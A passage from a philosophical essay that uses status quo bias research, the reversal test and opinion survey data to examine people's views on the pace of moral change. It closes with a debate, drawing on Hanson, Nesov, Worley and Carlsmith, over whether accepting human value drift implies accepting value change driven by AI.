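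Car insurance provides a cleaner comparison. By default, New Jersey drivers got a cheaper policy that limited their right to sue, and they could pay extra for the full right. Pennsylvania drivers got the full right by default and could give it up for a discount. When researchers presented the two schemes to separate groups, 23 percent of those given the New Jersey version bought the full right, and 53 percent of those given the Pennsylvania version kept it. According to Xiao and colleagues, the gap was wider among real drivers, at 20 percent in New Jersey and 75 percent in Pennsylvania. Some real drivers may never have read the form, but this can't explain the choices of people whom researchers asked directly.

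Kahneman and colleagues attribute people's preference for what they already have mostly to loss aversion, a tendency to give losses about twice the weight of equal gains. In one experiment, half the students in a class received a pen. Later, 56 percent of them chose a pen over two chocolate bars, compared with 24 percent of the other students. The students with pens had not rated pens as any more attractive than the others had, but they disliked giving them up.

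Loss aversion could produce Ruth's two refusals. Suppose a slightly faster pace of change would gain 6 units of good and lose 4, while a slightly slower pace would gain 4 and lose 6. Faster change would be a net gain of 2 units. But if Ruth counts losses double, faster change scores 6 − 8 = −2 and slower change 4 − 12 = −8, so she rejects both. She need not believe the old pace was ideal, and may never have compared it with any other. On Nebel's view, some of the extra weight she gives losses may not be a mistake.

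### Existing practices and old ones

Psychologists have also tested whether people think better of something merely because it exists or has lasted. Christian Crandall and colleagues found that people accepted torture more readily when they read that their country's soldiers had already used it than when they read that it was new, according to *Effectiveness framing and attitudes toward torture* (2013). This is closer to Ruth's subject than investments are, because it concerns a moral judgement, and soldiers' past use of torture does not justify using it again.

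*Longer is Better?*, from the University of Arkansas, describes five experiments by Eidelman, Pattershall and Crandall. The researchers gave people different figures for how long a university's degree requirement had been in force, and people rated it more highly the older they thought it was. The same happened with acupuncture, a painting and an oak tree. Age is a poor reason to find a tree more beautiful, though people might reasonably think that a medical treatment wouldn't have lasted if it didn't work.

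In the last experiment, everyone tasted the same chocolate. Half were told that the brand had been on sale for 3 years and half that it had been on sale for 73 years. Those told 73 years liked it more. When the psychologists asked for reasons, people mentioned things like taste and texture, but nobody mentioned the brand's age. Those who thought the brand was old also gave taste more weight. So if Ruth offers a reason for her preferred pace, we should judge the reason on its merits. She may be honest and still have given it more weight because it supports the pace she knows.

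However, someone can like old things without liking the current pace of change. If Ruth values moral views because they are long-standing, she will see every change as a loss and should welcome slower change. That would explain only her first refusal. For a bias of this kind to explain both refusals, she must be attached to the pace itself. And if she preferred whichever pace had lasted longest, she would choose something like the medieval one, since the current pace is very recent.

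*Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) reports two studies in which people who resisted change showed the usual preference for long-standing or common things, while people who accepted change rated such things less favourably. An average over both groups could hide two opposite biases. Someone might welcome faster moral change because the old views are old. Asking them about slower change would not expose this bias, since opposing it is consistent with welcoming faster change.

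### Leaving the experience machine

Few experiments test a philosophical judgement by reversing the scenario. The best-known ones use Nozick's experience machine, which simulates experiences. Most people say they would not plug in, and many philosophers have concluded that people care about living in contact with reality. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) suggests that status quo bias and a dislike of risk may explain the refusal instead.

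In earlier experiments, De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation, and then asked if they wanted to unplug. One group heard nothing about their real lives, another heard that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and a third heard that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. Most students in the prisoner group preferred to stay in the simulation, but so did about half of the students in each of the other groups, which is surprising if people care so much about reality.

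Each group had only about 24 students, so the margin of error on a figure of one half is around 20 percentage points. The philosopher Basil Smith also objected that students who unplugged would lose the friends and family they knew. His own experiments indicated that this concern could account for a good part of the apparent bias. Wanting to keep one's friends is not a mistake, and Ruth could similarly be protecting particular people and customs rather than a pace.

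Dan Weijers tried to separate these influences by changing Nozick's story in stages. Removing irrelevant distractions changed the share of people who chose reality by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger changed it by another 12, and making neither life the stranger's status quo changed it by 12 more. The status quo therefore accounted for less than a third of the 40-point total shift, though its contribution might have differed if Weijers had removed it first.

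According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, revisionist work has undermined philosophers' traditional confidence in Nozick's argument. But someone can be biased towards the life they have and also care about reality.

### Asking the same question twice

All this assumes that people's answers reflect settled views. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong asked people to judge the same acts in a set of moral dilemmas three times, about a week apart, and some of their ratings changed. If Ruth might answer the question about slower change differently next week, her two refusals are weaker evidence.

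The calculation about Martin can include this. Treat his opposition to a rise in intelligence as settled, but suppose that when someone asks him about a fall, there is a 0.2 chance that he gives the opposite of his usual answer. If he is biased, the chance that he rejects the fall is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If he is not, it is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. With even odds of bias at the start,

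P(bias | rejects both) = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.23) ≈ 0.71

This is well below the original 0.92. If he answers three times and we take the majority answer, the probability rises to about 0.80, as long as his slips are independent. The interviews would have to be far enough apart that he doesn't remember what he said before.

Some people give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a change of mind after the reversal question is also weaker evidence of bias. Researchers could estimate how many people would have changed their answers anyway by asking a second group the original question twice, without mentioning the opposite change, and comparing the two groups.

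### An experiment on the pace of moral change

Someone could adapt the water question to Ruth's case. Three groups of participants would read about an imaginary country where support for a moral reform typically grows from 20 to 80 percent of the population in 30, 60 or 120 years, depending on the group. Everyone would see the same list of reforms, because otherwise people given different speeds might picture different changes. Participants would then say how long the next reform should take.

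If the stated pace has no influence, the three groups should give about the same answer on average. If it influences them as much as the previous commissioner's decision influenced the students, the 120-year group's average should be about 21 years longer than the 30-year group's.

A gap like that might have causes other than status quo bias. Participants might think that the country had settled on its pace for a good reason, or that its schools and laws depended on it. So the experimenters should add to the story that the pace came about by accident and that changing it would cause no expense or disruption. The number might also influence people's answers, as the first price in a negotiation can. To check for this, a fourth and fifth group could read that a neighbouring country takes 30 or 120 years, and learn nothing about the pace in their own. If their answers differed just as much, the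 cause would be the number and not the status quo.

Participants would then take the reversal test, saying whether a pace one tenth faster than the stated one would be better, and whether one a tenth slower would. Someone who firmly believes that 60 years is best should want slower change in the 30-year country and faster change in the 120-year country, and should reject both changes only in the 60-year country. Someone who prefers whatever pace already exists would reject both changes in all three countries.

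The experiment can reveal bias in the group, but it can't sort individuals in this way because each participant sees only one country. If everyone has a single best pace, and things get steadily worse on either side of it, nobody without bias would reject both small changes in more than one of the countries. Without bias, the shares of people who reject both in the three groups should therefore total at most 100 percent. If half of each group rejected both, the total would be 150 percent, and some of them would have to be biased toward the status quo.

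Random errors would not produce this result. If people gave the wrong answer 20 percent of the time, an unbiased person would have a 64 percent chance of rejecting both changes in the country with the pace they think is best, and a 16 percent chance in each of the other two, for a total of 96 percent. A habit of saying no to every question could push the total over 100 percent, so half the participants should instead be asked whether each change would be worse.

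A total below 100 percent would not prove that people are free of bias, because nobody has lived in the imaginary country, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected people to cling more tightly to a status quo they had lived with. Researchers could try a second version about the participants' own country, where some moral views have changed quickly and others slowly, so different groups could read different true accounts of the usual pace. If people who read about the fast changes preferred a faster pace than people who read about the slow ones, and both groups rejected making their preferred pace slightly faster or slower, Ruth would have more reason to wonder whether she would have defended a different pace if she had remembered one.

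## Surveys and historical records of changing values

Ruth prefers the pace of moral change that she lived through, but that pace varied widely on at least one question in the General Social Survey, which NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972. The survey asks whether sexual relations between two adults of the same sex are always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes or not wrong at all. According to counts in its *homosex* table, 11 percent of those who picked one of the four answers in 1973 said "not wrong at all". The share was 13 percent in 1990 and 62 percent in 2021. At the rate of change between 1973 and 1990, it would have taken about five hundred years to reach 62 percent.

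Change sped up similarly in Britain. According to The Conversation's *The UK now ranks as one of the most socially liberal countries*, 12 percent of the British public thought homosexuality justifiable in 1981, 33 percent in 2009 and 66 percent in 2022. Support for a reform would take about 80 years to rise from 20 to 80 percent at the average rate from 1981 to 2009, and about 24 years at the average rate from 2009 to 2022.

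Values also change faster on some questions than on others. Downey's *Sexual morality* found that the share of Americans who think premarital sex is always or almost always wrong fell from about 47 percent to about 20 percent between 1972 and 2024. Disapproval of extramarital sex barely changed over the same period, and nearly everyone still disapproves of it.

| Opinion | Years | Change | Points per year |
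|---|---|---|---|
| Same-sex relations not wrong at all, US | 1973–1990 | 11% to 13% | +0.1 |
| Same-sex relations not wrong at all, US | 1990–2021 | 13% to 62% | +1.6 |
| Homosexuality justifiable, Britain | 1981–2009 | 12% to 33% | +0.8 |
| Homosexuality justifiable, Britain | 2009–2022 | 33% to 66% | +2.5 |
| Premarital sex always or almost always wrong, US | 1972–2024 | 47% to 20% | −0.5 |

Values don't change in the same direction in every country. *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) uses World Values Survey data from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Between the first survey and the last, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 percent in Australia but rose from 32 to 49 percent in Pakistan. Of the 40 values tracked, 27 became more different across countries, although neighbouring countries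 grew more alike. This counts somewhat against Hanson's view that the world's cultures are merging into one.

An average over many questions is the closest measure of the general pace of value change. Downey's *Do People Get More Conservative With Age?* combines 53 General Social Survey questions on which liberals and conservatives tend to differ. The average share of conservative answers fell by 16.4 percentage points from 1972 to 2024, or about 3 points a decade. At a pace one tenth faster, it would have fallen by 18 points. Ruth could not have noticed a difference of 1.6 points over half a century, so if she is sure that the slightly faster pace would have been worse, her confidence can't come from experience of it. This average also understates how much opinion moves, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

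She could instead defend a pace for each question separately. But then she would be discussing particular reforms, and how fast she thinks each should go will probably depend on whether she thinks it is good.

All these figures record opinions, which can change while ultimate values stay the same, as in the example of lending at interest. Downey points out that multiple-choice answers do not show whether a person objects to premarital sex because of religion or because of disease. He conjectures that objections based on immediate harm are more stable than those based on religion or social norms. If so, the opinions that have changed fastest may be those closest to ultimate values, but this is a guess.

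### A forecast that missed a reversal

Opinion can also reverse. In *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, Ghenis (2026) tested whether AI models could predict answers to the General Social Survey. Ghenis gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, six figures from the same-sex series, ending with 62 percent for 2021, and asked for the 2024 figure. GPT-4o forecast 69 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 66 to 72. The actual figure was 54.7 percent.

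Assuming no change would have given an error of about 7 points, half of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's forecast also implied that the rise would speed up, from 5 points in the previous three years to 7 in the next three. An older model had done better over a longer span. Given data up to 2010, it predicted the 2024 answers to 16 questions with an average error of 6.4 points, compared with 9.2 for assuming no change. But Ghenis warns that this model's training data may have included some of the later trends.

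The survey's own counts, 62 percent for 2021 and 61 percent for 2022, mostly match the figures Ghenis used. Ghenis appears not to have weighted the answers to make the sample representative, which may be why the political scientist Ryan Burge, quoted by Baptist News Global, puts 2022 at 63 percent. Ghenis calls the fall the first reversal in over thirty years, although the counts show a small dip from 33 to 31 percent between 2002 and 2004.

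A change in method might explain part of the fall. NORC's *What's New in 2024* cautions that differences between recent and earlier results may come from new ways of collecting answers introduced during the pandemic. But the 2024 survey used the same design as the 2022 survey, and the share still fell from 61 to 55 percent. If the two surveys had about the same number of respondents, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about 3 points.

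Other evidence supports the direction of the change, though not its exact size. Downey's smoothed estimate from the same survey shows opposition to same-sex relations rising only slightly since 2020. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that in a separate poll, the share of Americans who consider gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71 percent in 2022 to 64 percent in 2023 and 62 percent in May 2026. Ghenis suspects that the 2024 result is mostly short-term noise from an unusually polarised election year, but four years of lower Gallup figures make this less likely. The 2026 Gallup figure is still far above the 40 percent recorded in 2001.

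People who know the data well also missed the reversal. After Gallup's figure dropped in 2023, Downey (2023) said he would bet on a rise of at least 3 points the next year, partly because "In general, the moral circle expands." The figure stayed at about 64 percent.

Opinion can move quickly in either direction, which complicates the question put to Ruth. Gallup found that moral acceptance of same-sex relations among Republicans fell by 21 points in the four years to 2026. This fall of more than 5 points a year is faster than any change in the table, although a figure for one party rests on a smaller sample. Someone who objects to this fall but not to an equally fast rise, or the reverse, is objecting to the direction of the change rather than its speed.

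### Changed minds and new generations

A country's opinion can change because people change their minds, or because young adults with different views replace older people who die. Replacement alone is slow. Suppose again that people keep the views they form at 20 and live to 80. If every 20-year-old from now on adopts a new view, it will take 60 years to reach all adults. After 15 years, only a quarter of adults will hold it. So a shift that takes 15 years instead of 60, like the one Ruth objects to, requires many adults to change their minds.

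Downey estimated how much generational replacement and people changing their minds each contributed to the shift in American views of same-sex relations between 1987 and 2018. He fitted a statistical model that included both the year people were born and the year they answered, then recalculated the trend with one of the two held constant. The share who thought such relations were wrong fell by about 46 percentage points. Generational replacement alone would have lowered it by about 12 points, and changed minds alone by about 29. The two don't add up to 46 because the model is not linear in percentage points.

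Most moral change comes more from younger generations replacing older ones than from people changing their minds. Across the 53 questions, Downey attributes about 11.8 points of the 16.4-point change to replacement and 4.6 to changed minds. King's College London's *How Britain became socially liberal in just 30 years* (2019) likewise attributes part of Britain's change to baby boomers replacing a generation born before the Second World War.

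These estimates give some support to Fukuyama's worry about longer lives. Without generational replacement between 1972 and 2024, average opinion would have moved a little over a quarter as far as it did, assuming people had changed their minds just as much. The estimates also show the limits of his claim that people settle their outlook by early adulthood. Americans became slightly more liberal on average as they aged, and many changed their minds about same-sex relations in middle age or later.

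Fast change may be better guided than slow change. More than 90 percent of Americans born in the first two decades of the twentieth century thought homosexuality wrong, and Downey finds that they died without changing their minds. Opinion changed as their grandchildren replaced them, without any of the earlier holders endorsing the change. But people born in the 1940s and 1950s grew more tolerant after 1990. They had held the old view themselves and gave it up, which is some evidence that others who held it would have done the same after learning more.

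The strength of this evidence depends on why people's views of homosexuality changed. Downey thinks the most likely cause is that advocates made gay people more visible. He cites a 1989 book by Marshall Kirk and Hunter Madsen, who had backgrounds in psychology and advertising and wanted to make homosexuality visible and boring. A woman who finds out that her brother is gay, and sees that the harms she feared do not follow, has learned something relevant, whereas someone who stopped minding after seeing enough advertisements may not have reflected at all. Downey also tested whether the decline of religion caused the change and found that it explained only a small part of the change since 1990.

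People who change their minds can also change them back, and some Americans seem to have done so recently. According to Ghenis, the share who answered "not wrong at all" fell in every age group between 2021 and 2024, including a drop from 79 to 69 percent among people under 30. Generational replacement makes little difference in three years, and it was still pushing towards acceptance. Ruth might prefer replacement because it is steadier, but it is steadier only because it does not depend on persuading adults, and she herself came to accept most of what changed in her lifetime.

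### Polls about the pace of change

In May 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 10,188 American adults whether views on issues related to people who are transgender or nonbinary were changing too quickly, not quickly enough or at about the right pace (Parker, Horowitz and Brown, 2022, *U.S. Adults Have Complex Views on Gender Identity and Transgender Issues*). It also asked whether society had gone too far in accepting transgender people, had not gone far enough or had been about right.

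| Question | Too much | Too little | About right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace at which views are changing | 43% | 26% | 28% |
| Extent of society's acceptance | 38% | 36% | 23% |

The two questions measure different things. In response to them, 36 percent of adults thought acceptance had not gone far enough, but only 26 percent wanted views to change more quickly, so at least 10 percent wanted more acceptance without wanting a faster pace. Similarly, at least 5 percent thought views were changing too quickly but did not think acceptance had gone too far. This second group is the clearest example of people who object only to the speed of change, and it may be much larger, because the totals give only a minimum.

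Under the reversal test, the 28 percent who thought the pace about right most clearly need to justify their view, since they seem to reject both faster and slower change. But the poll did not measure how much variation in pace they would accept, and only those who would object to even a slightly faster or slower pace have much to justify. Others may have chosen the middle answer because they had no opinion, and the experiments on status quo bias give reason to expect that some chose it because it described the present.

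The 26 percent who wanted faster change chose a direction, so the test gives no reason to accuse them of status quo bias. The same is true of most of the 43 percent, many of whom probably thought acceptance had already gone too far and would welcome slower change or a reversal.

Ruth could be an exception. If she thinks moral change has already sped up, she would answer "too quickly", but would also reject any pace slower than the one she remembers. She would be defending an old status quo, which a pollster could not detect by asking only about the present pace. The pollster would have to ask what pace she wants, and then whether a slightly slower one would be even better.

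People may also be mistaken about what is changing. When 43 percent said that views were changing too quickly, the share of Americans who believed that sex at birth determines gender had risen from 54 percent in 2017 to 56 percent in 2021 and 60 percent in 2022, so opinion on that question was moving away from the newer view. People who said "too quickly" may have been thinking of laws, schools or television, or of opinion among the young. Adults over 65 were the most likely to give that answer and adults under 30 the most likely to say "not quickly enough", but the two groups may have had different changes in mind.

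More recent polls mostly concern the direction of change rather than its pace. In a survey from 2023 and 2024, the Pew Research Center (2025) asked whether greater social acceptance of transgender people was a change for the better or for the worse. Among Americans who identify with a religion, 45 percent said worse and 32 percent better. Among those without one, 22 percent said worse and 58 percent better. Someone who answers "worse" can want the trend to reverse without contradiction, so these answers do not show who is attached to a particular pace.

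Events since 2022 make a natural version of the test possible. Gallup found that the share of Americans who consider changing one's gender morally acceptable fell from 46 percent in 2021 to 38 percent in 2026. Pew drew its 2022 sample from a standing panel, so it could repeat the pace question to members who first answered "about right." If they give the same answer now that opinion is moving the other way, they may approve of whatever is happening. Some will have a better reason, such as thinking that acceptance had gone too far and needed a small correction. But anyone who thought so in 2022 should have been uneasy about the pace then.

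### Beliefs about decline and about the future

Many people think morals are getting worse. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) collected 177 survey questions that pollsters asked a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84 percent of the questions, most people said morality had declined, and the belief was no more common at the end of the period than at the beginning. Results from 59 other countries were similar.

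Mastroianni and Gilbert argue that moral decline is an illusion. Pollsters had asked people about current behaviour, for example whether anyone had treated them with disrespect the day before or whether they had let a stranger go ahead of them in a queue. The answers hardly changed over 55 years. In one of Mastroianni and Gilbert's own studies, people rated how kind, honest, nice and good others were at different times, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 5.13 for the year the participant was born and 4.27 for the present. The rating for 20 years before the participant's birth was about the same as for the birth year. People of different ages therefore placed the start of the decline at different dates, each around their own birth.

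The suggested explanation for the perceived decline is that people hear more bad news than good about strangers, while bad memories fade faster than good ones. It correctly predicted that people would see no decline before they were born, when they had no memories to fade, and less decline, or none, among people they knew. These results make the explanation plausible, but they could have other causes.

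The study concerns everyday kindness and honesty, and Mastroianni and Gilbert left out questions on topics whose moral importance had changed a lot, so it isn't evidence that values have stayed the same. But it could help explain why people want moral change to slow down. If someone believes that people become less decent every year, faster change will seem to do the damage sooner. They would welcome slower change and so pass the reversal test, even though that belief is probably false.

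The belief that morality is declining might even explain why Ruth rejects both faster and slower change. Participants who thought morality was declining overall still recognised progress on particular issues, and 59 percent said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. Ruth may think of a general decline when asked about faster change, but think of the cane when asked about slower change, and be glad that it went when it did. Her answers would then come from two different pictures of moral change rather than from attachment to the present pace. An interviewer could check this by naming the same reforms in both questions. If Ruth still rejected both changes, this explanation would fail.

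People who expect later generations to agree with them could instead favor faster change, because they see it as a quicker route to the right answer. Downey's bet on the next Gallup poll rested partly on this kind of expectation. The impatience of adults under 30 in Pew's survey might also rest on it, if they assume that opinion is moving toward their views.

Such a person would also pass the reversal test. But they need a reason to expect agreement, and people with opposite views can't all be right to expect it. An American born in 1905 who thought homosexuality wrong belonged to a large majority for most of their life, and might well have expected their great-grandchildren to agree. If they had therefore welcomed faster moral change, they would have been supporting a shift away from their own view.

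## Accepting human drift while opposing AI-driven value change

Ruth has come to accept most of the moral change she has lived through. Suppose she also dreads a future in which AI systems are more powerful than people and have values unlike ours. Defenders of the parity argument think these two attitudes conflict. They have in mind AI successors that would one day make most of the important decisions, not chatbots that sway their users' opinions.

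### The parity argument in steps

Nesov wrote *Value Deathism* in 2010 to answer two people who had accepted value change. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had written that human values have evolved over time and would probably go on evolving together with AI. Hanson had agreed in a blog post, *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, that it is "ok (if not ideal)" if our descendants' values differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'. Together with Hanson's later writing, these statements suggest the following argument:

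1. Human values have changed a great deal, and even without AI they would go on changing until our descendants' values were very different from ours.
2. Nobody controls this change, and reflection explains little of it.
3. We should accept it anyway.
4. AI-driven value change is not different in any way that matters.
5. So we should accept AI-driven value change too.

Goertzel and Hanson had different reasons for accepting human drift. Goertzel doubted that human value is fragile, so he had less reason to fear change. Hanson thought uncontrolled evolution in a competitive world would inevitably produce creatures who behave in ways we dislike. He accepted this because trying to prevent it with a world government seemed even riskier. But his argument depends on the risks of prevention, which might be different for AI. Someone who found an easy and safe way to keep AI systems' values close to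 ours could agree with Hanson about world government and still use that method.

Hanson's 2025 review, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, uses the comparison differently, as an objection to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In Hanson's paraphrase, they argue that we can learn little from an AI's training about what it will want once it is far more powerful, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. They also argue that most of the things it might want would lead it to kill us, and that its future would contain hardly any joy. Hanson replies that this argument proves too much, because it applies equally to any descendants changed by selection or training. If we divide future creatures into a small "us" and a much bigger "them", we can't predict what "they" will want either, so by the same reasoning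 we should expect them to kill us.

In this version, people who fear AI successors need only explain why they don't fear human ones. They don't have to accept AI-driven change. A commenter under the review answers with a comparison to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a good engine, and random changes to a working one will break it, but engineers who know what they are doing can change the design safely. Similarly, the commenter thinks fun will survive only if beings who love fun deliberately make others who love it.

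On this view, change is dangerous when nobody is guiding it, so unguided human drift would be dangerous too. That defends the fear of AI, but it also makes ordinary history look alarming, unless people have guided it more than Hanson thinks. Lantz paraphrases Hanson as saying that people mostly go along with the world as it changes, and that arguments are seldom an important force.

### Where the reversal question comes in

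Ruth might say that AI would change values too fast. We can then ask whether she would also like human values to change more slowly. As before, she is consistent if she would, or if she only sets an upper limit that human change has stayed below. She has more to explain if she wants human change to be neither slightly faster nor slightly slower.

But in the future she fears, unlike the past she accepts, the successors are machines and the change is faster. Varying these two factors separately gives four cases. In each, the successors start out with values like ours.

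| Who holds the changing values | At the old pace | Fifty times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Human descendants | Ruth accepts this | Not yet asked |
| AI successors | Not yet asked | Ruth opposes this |

Hanson thinks fast human change is a real prospect. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he assumes that humans are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed at roughly the rate of technology and the economy, and that this rate will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the old pace, a shift in moral opinion that used to take sixty years would take about fourteen months.

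If Ruth finds fast human change just as bad as fast AI change, and wouldn't mind AI successors whose values changed slowly, she objects to the pace and agrees with Hanson that AI makes no difference in itself. If she would accept fast human change but not slow AI change, pace isn't what bothers her, and asking about slower human change won't reveal much. She needs to name some other difference between people and machines. She might also object to both fast human change and slow AI change, which would mean she has two separate reasons.

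Hanson reports that most people who answered him said they worried far more about AI with the wrong values than about humans with them. They presumed that such humans would still share much more of what we value than the AI would, but couldn't say much about why. Replies to a blogger are a poor sample, and people often struggle to explain a sound judgment. Still, they gave a reason that someone could investigate, which Ruth has not done if she simply rejects both faster and slower change.

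A commenter in another discussion on LessWrong came closer to defending a normal human pace, saying it was unhealthy to change one's ideology every day or to keep the same one from age 12 to age 80. This rejects both a faster and a slower pace, but the two extremes differ by a factor of nearly 25,000, so the belief that the best pace lies somewhere between them is hardly suspicious. For AI, the same commenter preferred goals that evolve over millions of years to goals that change in seconds or never change, which isn't a defence of the human pace. Another commenter preferred an AI whose values never change, because its designers would have to get them right only once.

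### Is acceptance only resignation?

Nesov thinks Goertzel and Hanson are making the same mistake as people who approve of death. Death is bad but seems almost impossible to avoid, so people comfort themselves by deciding that it isn't real or that it is good. Nesov objects that whether something is bad doesn't depend on whether we can prevent it, and that losing our values gradually is just as great a loss, even if it is easier to excuse.

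This only partly answers Hanson, who said that drift wasn't ideal and that we would dislike the results, so he wasn't pretending that the loss is good. But it explains how someone could accept human drift while opposing AI-driven change. Human drift has always happened and nobody knows how to stop it, whereas people build AI systems and could decide not to. If Ruth accepts human drift only because she thinks it is inevitable, she has no favourable judgment of it to extend to AI. The premise that we should accept human drift then supports the parity argument much less than it seems to.

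One commenter replied that what is possible should affect what we want, so someone who longs to square the circle with Euclidean geometry should stop wanting to when they learn that it can't be done. This is good advice about how to spend one's time, but a patient with an incurable disease can sensibly stop looking for a cure and still think the disease is bad. If someone then discovers a cure, the patient should be glad to take it.

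Another commenter mentioned puberty, which gives people a strong new desire that they didn't reason their way into. Most adults would say that valuing sex doesn't leave them so much worse off that they would want to get rid of the desire. An eight-year-old boy who finds kissing disgusting might likewise refuse a pill that would make him like it. Both would be keeping the values they have, as we would expect from status quo bias, but also if each is judging by their own values.

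Puberty is a good counterexample to the claim that we should regret every unguided change, but it is less helpful as a model for AI. A boy approaching puberty can see that his parents and older cousins have been through it and still love their families and enjoy football. Nobody can look at a society that AI successors have run for a thousand years. And if puberty turned people into murderers, we wouldn't be reassured that they were happy with the change.

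The commenter who wrote about lending at interest made the separate point that our values may be better than our ancestors' because we know more. Another commenter admitted that drift is bad in the literal sense, but expected and wanted to update their values as the future unfolded. If they didn't live to see it, their second choice was for the decisions to go to others who had. A freeze would frustrate this value, which the commenter holds now. It gives Ruth a reason to welcome successors who learn and reflect, whether human or not, but no reason to welcome those whose values have changed in some other way.

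### Attachment to present values

Gordon Worley, who also writes on LessWrong, finds it odd to think of value drift as bad. If anything, he thinks it is good, because it reflects new evidence and more time to think. The best explanation he could find for why people resist it is that they are attached to their present values and fear impermanence, not that they believe on principle that those values are best. He applies this to the goals people set for AI as well as to their own lives.

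Hanson (2023) gives a similar explanation in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* He thinks people treat AI systems as alien partly out of prejudice against metal minds and partly out of "fear of change", made worse by ignorance of what future AI will be like. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he adds that people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in detail. He gives the example of nuclear energy fifty years ago, when the public had an unusually vivid picture of a future with it and in effect voted against it.

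The reversal test can't show whether Worley is right about a particular person. Clara, who agrees with Nesov, would also like human values to drift less, so she passes. Nebel's criterion is more useful. Suppose Clara wants future people to value honesty, and then a survey convinces her that most people stopped caring about it years ago. If she wanted to preserve honesty because it was a present value, she should now want to preserve people's indifference to it. If she would rather people valued honesty again, her preference doesn't depend on the status quo, and Worley is wrong about her.

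Clara cares about honesty partly because of how her parents raised her, and she might have cared about something else. A commenter objected that this is true of every value, so it can't help anyone decide which values to give up. Worley answered that he was making no claim about what people should do. But he also said that he wouldn't consider any value worth preserving against drift, which sounds like advice.

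Worley has a better argument from fairness. He asks people who want to stop their friends from drifting away from charitable causes to imagine racists arranging incentives to keep their own friends racist whatever the evidence. Most of us would object to that. This is a good reason to be wary of stopping people from changing their minds, but it doesn't apply as easily to choosing values for an AI that doesn't exist yet. The stakes may also differ because, as another commenter pointed out, one ordinary person's future values have little effect on the world, whereas the values of an AI with great power over the future could decide what happens to everybody. Worley also allowed that keeping AI close to current human values may still be a good, cautious plan.

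### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants more of the parity argument than most of its critics do, but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), he reconstructs Hanson's accusation that people who worry about AI treat it as an alien out-group. These people fear AI more than future humans because they expect AI to be more violent and to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson denies both differences, so he attributes the extra fear to an arbitrary preference for one's own group.

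Suppose Hanson is right that, without AI, human values will drift until our descendants create a world that we would consider worthless even if we fully understood it. Carlsmith answers that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to influence human values more. According to the parity argument, if we accept human drift, we should also accept AI-driven change. Carlsmith points out that one can just as well start from the premise that AI-driven change is bad and conclude that human drift is bad too.

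The benefit of preventing only AI-driven value change depends on how bad human drift would be. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the long-run future would be worth 100 if people guided all value change well, and only 5 if AI systems' values drifted freely. If human drift would leave it worth 10, preventing AI-driven change alone gains just 5, while guiding both kinds gains 95. So Hanson's pessimism about human descendants, if correct, weakens the case for worrying only about AI. But if human drift would leave the future worth 60, preventing AI-driven change alone gains 55. These figures leave out people alive today, who have reason to care whether an AI kills them, whatever happens in the long run.

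Hanson asks whether we aren't glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because nearly any creature is glad nobody gave it different values. If we carelessly filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would be glad we hadn't given them other values, but that wouldn't show we had done well.

Carlsmith asks whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made our values more Greek. One traditional answer is yes. Aristotle defended slavery, but he might have changed his mind if someone could have explained to him why it is wrong. In that case, preventing later people from abolishing slavery would have been a mistake by his own standards. In the terms used earlier, abolition would be guided change.

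Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he doesn't think reason had much to do with how values changed. Carlsmith takes him to hold that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should exert as little control over future values as they did. If so, we should expect our descendants to horrify us in the same way, and it is hard to see why that would be good.

In Lantz's paraphrase of their conversation, Hanson and Mowshowitz disagree about what the ancient Greeks would think of our values. Mowshowitz expects that an average ancient Greek, after a temporary shock, would see a lot of good in our world and endorse most of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson lists changes that he thinks would appal the Greeks: we no longer worship their gods or honour family lineages, we talk back to our elders, and we care more about romance than about family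 duty. Mowshowitz replies that many of the old norms served a purpose that no longer exists. He says people worshipped Apollo for practical reasons, and someone who learned that worship had no practical benefit might happily stop. Hanson doubts that most people saw their attitudes to marriage, war or death as practical.

We can't ask the ancient Greeks to settle this question, but it is the right one to argue about. Some of the changes on Hanson's list probably pass Carlsmith's test and others don't, so the history of human values is likely to be only partly reassuring. Ruth needn't accept or reject all the changes of the last 2,500 years. She could approve of abolition and regret the loss of something else the Greeks valued.

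Carlsmith thinks people should leave room for moral progress that they would endorse, rather than fix today's opinions in place. He also doesn't think that influencing future values amounts to brainwashing. Imagine a boulder rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who cares only about making paperclips. If you push the boulder towards a button that creates Bill instead, who cares about moral duty, you haven't changed Sally's mind, because she never had one. Carlsmith concedes that this doesn't describe current AI training, which doesn't create a mind from scratch and raises more serious worries about brainwashing. Ruth's grandchildren will be in a similar position to those AIs once they are born.

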